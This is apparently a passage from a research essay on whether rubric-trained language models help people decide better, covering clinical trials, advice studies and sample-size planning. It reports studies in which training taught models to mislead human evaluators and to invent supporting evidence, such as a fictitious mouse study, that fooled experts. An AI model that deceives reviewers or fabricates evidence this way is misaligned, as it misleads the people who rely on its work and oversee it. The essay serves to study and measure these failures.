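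Even the physicians agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47. If only one clinician judged each answer, the comparison would partly measure that clinician's taste, so it is better to use several, as Goel and colleagues did.

### Whether manner can win experts over

Blinded reviewers don't know who wrote an answer, but they still see its style. If training makes a model's answers sound more authoritative, a reviewer who can't check the content may rate them higher for that reason.

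Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier kind of training, rewards answers that people prefer instead of scoring them against a rubric. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

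The experts in Goel and colleagues' study had much more time and knew the subject, so they should have been harder to mislead. Their detailed answers also count against the idea that polish alone impressed them. They found the trained model's plans slightly less clear, although polished writing should make a plan seem clearer. They also complained of unnecessary work in the plans, which they would be unlikely to do if the writing had charmed them.

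It is harder to rule out that the experts were swayed by the appearance of rigour. A plan that lists extra control experiments and competing explanations looks sounder even if they would not change the conclusion. The high marks for requirements, soundness and likely results could all reflect this impression. The task instructions offered some protection by telling both models not to praise their own plans.

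The model trained on medical research also improved on machine-learning goals, by 15 per cent in relative terms, and did better on the preprints than the model trained on them. Goel and colleagues conclude that their models learned what makes a research plan good in general. The result could also mean that the models learned what makes a plan look good in general, and only model judges measured this transfer across fields.

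*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) shows how little a specialist may be able to tell from a well-written text. It describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. The training used a judge rather than a rubric. The judge learned to distinguish real abstracts from the model's, and the model's reward was the probability the judge gave to its abstract being real. The judge kept learning during training, so a trick that fooled it early on would not necessarily keep working.

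People who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to pick out the generated one. Five frontier models did the same. The table shows how often they wrongly picked the real abstract. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Experts wrong (%) | Model judges wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 55 | 35 |
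| Same model before training | 44 | 4 or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 0 |

The experts did no better than guessing with the trained model's abstracts. They had done only slightly better with the same model's abstracts before training, and each percentage has a margin of error of up to 9 points, so the training may have had little effect on their accuracy. The frontier models used as judges had almost always identified the earlier abstracts correctly, so in this task, at least, they detected signs that the experts missed. Their accuracy fell much more than the experts' did with the trained model's abstracts.

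One of the abstracts that fooled all five models and most of the experts proposes a treatment for acute kidney injury. It reports that a nanomedicine had already worked in mice, and better than bardoxolone methyl, which it calls the most advanced drug of its kind in development. The model that wrote the abstract was given only a title and had no experimental results of its own. The real proposal with that title was about different particles, made from tellurium and caffeic acid.

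In a sample of abstracts, Bou and colleagues found that later ones were more coherently argued, with aims that tested their hypotheses and experiments that addressed alternative explanations. The model may therefore have learned something real about constructing a proposal. But it also learned to support the argument with invented evidence, which readers could not check from the abstract alone.

The experts in this study were trying to identify the generated abstract, not the better proposal. Someone who can't tell which abstract is real might still judge correctly which experiment is worth funding, so the result doesn't show that the machine-learning experts were wrong about the research plans. It does show that expertise and blinding are not enough to judge a text when its quality depends on facts outside it. Rubric training has the same problem, because an invented mouse study would satisfy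 a criterion that requires supporting evidence unless the judge could check the study.

Rubrics based on source documents can help a judge catch factual errors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues took 750 of their model's reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a date, to something plausible but wrong, leaving the style almost identical. The same judge scored both versions twice, once with a rubric based on the source documents and once with a rubric that a model had inferred from the question. The judge failed to score the original higher in 46 of the 750 pairs with the document-based rubric and in 99 with the inferred one.

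## Whether people decide better with the advice

No published trial appears to have compared the decisions of people given a rubric-trained model with those of people given its starting model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no human subjects in its experiments, and its ethics statement warns against using the trained models for medical advice.

Researchers have also tested how people use a language model's advice. Most of these trials used ordinary commercial models and did not vary the training, so they can't isolate the effect of rubrics, but they can still show how much people are likely to benefit when the advice they asked for improves.

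### Better records, similar recoveries

The most informative evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, because researchers there measured both the rated quality of care and what happened to the patients. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year as supervised interns. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the clinician fills in the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge. Penda gave GPT-4o instructions, examples and a summary of local guidelines, but did not train it further.

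*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, also rated visits, and its ratings showed larger reductions, of 19 and 22 per cent.

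The benefit was less clear in the patients' own reports. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. This relative reduction of about 12 per cent is close to what the physicians found, but it could easily be due to chance. The physicians saw only the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement they found may have been in the record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

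A later trial in the same network used a patient outcome, treatment failure, as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, still running GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified without knowing each patient's group.

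The tool again improved what the clinicians wrote. With it, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the clinical note and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. The groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

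Some of the advice never reached the patient because clinicians did not follow it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in the rest. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4 per cent.

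Fuller feedback might not have helped. In early tests, the tool kept raising red alerts about missing parts of the patient's history. Penda thought the points were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too drastically, and clinicians may start ignoring alerts that come too often. So Penda made the tool more lenient. That change would have lowered the tool's score under a rubric that gave a point for flagging each gap in the history.

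Both Penda studies compared having the tool with not having it, so neither can show whether GPT-4o's training made its advice better or worse. They are relevant to rubrics because they show that even a clear gain in blinded expert ratings leaves the effect on patients uncertain.

### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

Most people who ask a chatbot about their own lives can't check its advice against professional training, as clinicians can. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports an experiment on what such people do with the advice. The researchers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public, each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

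Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions. Immediately after the conversation, well-being, measured by combining several questionnaires, was slightly lower among people who had discussed a personal question than in the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only mean that people ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions and feel better.

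Harmful advice can't explain the lack of benefit, because a small model screened every message and blocked the potentially harmful ones, which made up 0.09 per cent of the total. The researchers trained this model using rubrics and sample answers that licensed professionals had written and graded, respectively. The advice participants received was therefore mostly safe, and they mostly followed it, yet they ended up no better off than people who had chatted about gardening or football. The comparison may be harsh, because a friendly chat about a hobby could have its own benefits. General well-being is also a crude measure of the quality of advice about, say, a job application.

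Luettgau and colleagues varied the model's instructions but not its training. Instructions to give more actionable advice slightly increased the number of suggestions for a given length of conversation, but did not change how often people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher than with impersonal advice, though no higher than in the hobby group.

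People followed consequential advice about as readily as trivial advice, which makes errors more harmful. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This protects people only if bad advice comes with visibly bad reasons. A model that has learned to explain its advice well could weaken that protection without giving better advice.

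People can also prefer advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 600 people took part in an experiment on how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their behaviour when real money was at stake. There is no correct amount to donate, so the experiment measures the advice's influence, not the quality of the decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat users' preferences as a substitute for decision outcomes.

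### Missing facts and badly chosen suggestions

In rubric training, the model usually answers a written case whose writer chose which facts to include, and the reward depends only on the model's reply. Real users have to decide what to mention. A parent who writes that "the baby" has a fever, without giving an age, may get advice that is sound for a one-year-old and follow it for a newborn. A rubric may give credit for asking the age or covering both possibilities, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the parent answers the question or reads far enough to find the advice that applies.

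Even professionals leave gaps in what they tell a model. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to writing up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. AI Consult can only assess what the clinician has typed, so its advice came too late to be useful. Penda had to coach the clinicians to write during the visit.

Users also choose which parts of an answer to act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp and gave the rest a standard business guide. The researchers had instructed the model to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, and to explain the benefits of each and how to carry it out.

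The adviser had no detectable effect on average. The estimated effect on a combined index of revenue and profit was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses started below the median in performance did about 8 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who started above it did about 15 per cent better. The evidence for the gain is weaker, and its confidence interval just includes zero.

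In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought the difference arose because the weaker performers had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the advice explains the difference, and attributes it to which suggestions the owners carried out. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers add that everyone received both generic ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas that fitted their business. The weaker performers more often acted on the generic ones, which tended to reduce their margins. The trial didn't randomise which suggestions people tried, so this explanation is less certain than the difference itself.

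If this is right, the coverage score has a weakness. A list gets credit for including the one suggestion that suits the business, even if the owner picks another. In the feverish newborn case, a parent who reads an answer that meets all five criteria may still choose the easiest item, giving the baby fluids, and wait until morning. Leaving out the home-care advice would have made the answer more useful but lowered its score.

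A single instruction may not always be best, since the stronger performers in Kenya received the same sort of lists and, if anything, benefited from them. A longer list seems to help people who can already tell which item suits them. Experts reviewing a model's answers can do this, so they may underestimate the trouble a list causes other readers.

### Correct advice that misleads

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate answer. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, give a formal account of how this happens. Let $R_0$ be the average payoff from people's decisions without advice, $R^*$ the payoff if they made perfect use of the information in the advice, and $R$ the payoff they actually get. The benefit of the advice is then

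$$R-R_0=(R^*-R_0)-(R^*-R)$$

The first bracket is the value of the information, and the second is the loss from how the advice presents it and how people read it. Extra true information can't lower the expected payoff of a perfect reader, who ignores whatever is irrelevant, so rewarding coverage makes sense for that reader as long as the extra statements are true. For a real reader, the additions can increase the loss by more than they increase the value of the information.

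Cheng and colleagues tested whether people decide better with a model's advice, using 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis of each question and could then change their answer. Over 939 decisions, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent.

Some of this gain may have come from participants simply thinking again, because no group reconsidered its answers without seeing an analysis. Among participants whose first answer was wrong, 36.4 per cent switched to the right answer when the model was right, and 17.4 per cent did so when the model was wrong. Some of the second group may have found a useful fact in the mistaken analysis, and others may have just reconsidered.

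Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3 per cent of cases when the model was wrong, but also in 5.6 per cent when it was right. One question described a patient who had earwax but could hear well. A participant chose the right answer, reasoning that nothing else was wrong, then switched to a wrong one after the analysis mentioned that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. A rubric for this question could easily award a point for mentioning hearing loss.

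The study covered eight models. Two were successive training stages of the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, which is the closest this literature comes to comparing a model with its own starting point. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers. In the second, direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Neither stage used rubrics as a reward.

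| Model | Model's own accuracy (%) | Wrong to right (% of decisions) | Right to wrong (% of decisions) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7 | 25.6 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 50.0 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 50.6 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

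Preference training made the Tülu model's analyses less likely to change participants' answers, for better or worse. Participants changed their answers in 19.0 per cent of cases after reading them, compared with 30.9 per cent at the earlier stage, and the net benefit barely changed. With an average of fewer than 120 decisions per model, the difference in harmful changes amounts to only a few decisions. The comparison does not test rubrics directly, but it shows that researchers can, at modest cost, measure how two stages of one model affect people's decisions.

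The rest of the table is more encouraging. The accurate models helped people much more than the inaccurate ones, so readers do benefit from a model's accuracy, though not fully. If rubric training made a model's medical answers more accurate, people would probably decide better with it. But there is little sign of that in the medical exam results, so any benefit to patients would have to come mainly from completeness and communication, the qualities whose effect depends most on the reader.

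### Research ideas after someone has tried them

A research plan can be judged by how the project turns out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of ideas for language-model research with experts' ratings of the finished work. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. In an earlier blinded study, experts had rated the AI's ideas higher than the human experts' ideas.

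Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each researcher an idea on a topic he or she had chosen, without saying whether a person or a model had thought of it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

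| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but that lead could be due to chance if each idea is counted once. The evidence that the AI's ideas fell further is much stronger. For most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

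This weakens one of the best results for rubric training, which is that Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained model's plans. Si and colleagues' reviewers were also experts, and they overestimated the AI's ideas before anyone tried them. However, Si and colleagues compared a model with people, whereas Goel and colleagues compared a model with an earlier version of itself. If both versions' plans fall short of expectations by the same amount, the trained version's plans are still better. They would lose that advantage if the additional experiments that impressed the experts turned out to be impractical or pointless. This is a real possibility, because the experts gave low marks for feasibility.

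### A trial of rubric training itself

A trial that isolates the effect of rubric training has to keep everything else the same. Developers would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one using a judge's rubric scores and the other using the same judge's direct ratings. Comparing the rubric-trained copy with the original model would show whether the training helped, and comparing it with the other copy would show whether the rubric was the reason. All three models need the same instructions, length limit and chat window.

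Medicine is a good place to start because the disagreement about rubric training is sharpest there and decisions about where to seek care have fairly clear right answers. Each participant would read a short account of someone's illness and then ask the assigned model about it. They would have to write their own questions, because a trial with ready-made questions would miss the effect of facts that people leave out. They would then choose whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day, book a routine appointment or stay at home.

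Before the trial, several physicians would decide on the right choice for each case and drop any case they couldn't agree on. The cases must include minor illnesses as well as emergencies, because a model that sent everybody to hospital would look excellent in a trial made up only of emergencies. Rubric training may encourage this kind of caution, since it greatly increased safety disclaimers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would also publish their main outcome measure and analysis plan in advance, and participants wouldn't know which model they had.

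*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned clinicians to different types of AI advice and gave each clinician four cases, one of which came without advice. The unaided case shows how well people decide on their own. Without it, a trial could show that people decide better with one model's advice than with another's, but not whether they decide worse with either than with no advice.

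The number of participants depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct decisions with the starting model and $p_2$ the share with the trained one. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the number of people per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

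The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, the expression in square brackets is 0.2500 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Detecting that rise therefore requires 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per arm. The test is two-sided because rubric training might also make decisions worse.

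| Correct decisions with the starting model (%) | With the trained model (%) | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | about 380 |
| 50 | 55 | about 1,560 |
| 50 | 52 | about 9,800 |

These figures assume one decision per person and a single comparison. With two main comparisons and the significance level halved to allow for both, detecting a five-point rise requires about 1,890 people per arm.

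Asking each person to decide several cases reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. If each person makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the total number of decisions has to rise by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. The sepsis researchers planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. With four decisions each, the single comparison above would then need between about 510 and 860 people per arm instead of 1,560.

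A trial of a single trained copy tests only that copy, not the training method, no matter how many people take part. The developers should train at least three copies with different random seeds and divide the participants among them. If people decide better with one copy and worse with another, that difference is a finding about rubric training that the average would not show.

Such a trial would measure what people choose in a described case, not what they do in a real one when they are frightened. Measuring real outcomes takes far more people because serious failures are rare. In clinics like Penda's, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent would take about 10,800 patients per arm by the same formula. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that patients of the same clinician would resemble each other enough to require 1.5 times as many, which raises the figure to about 16,200.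 Simulations after their trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.
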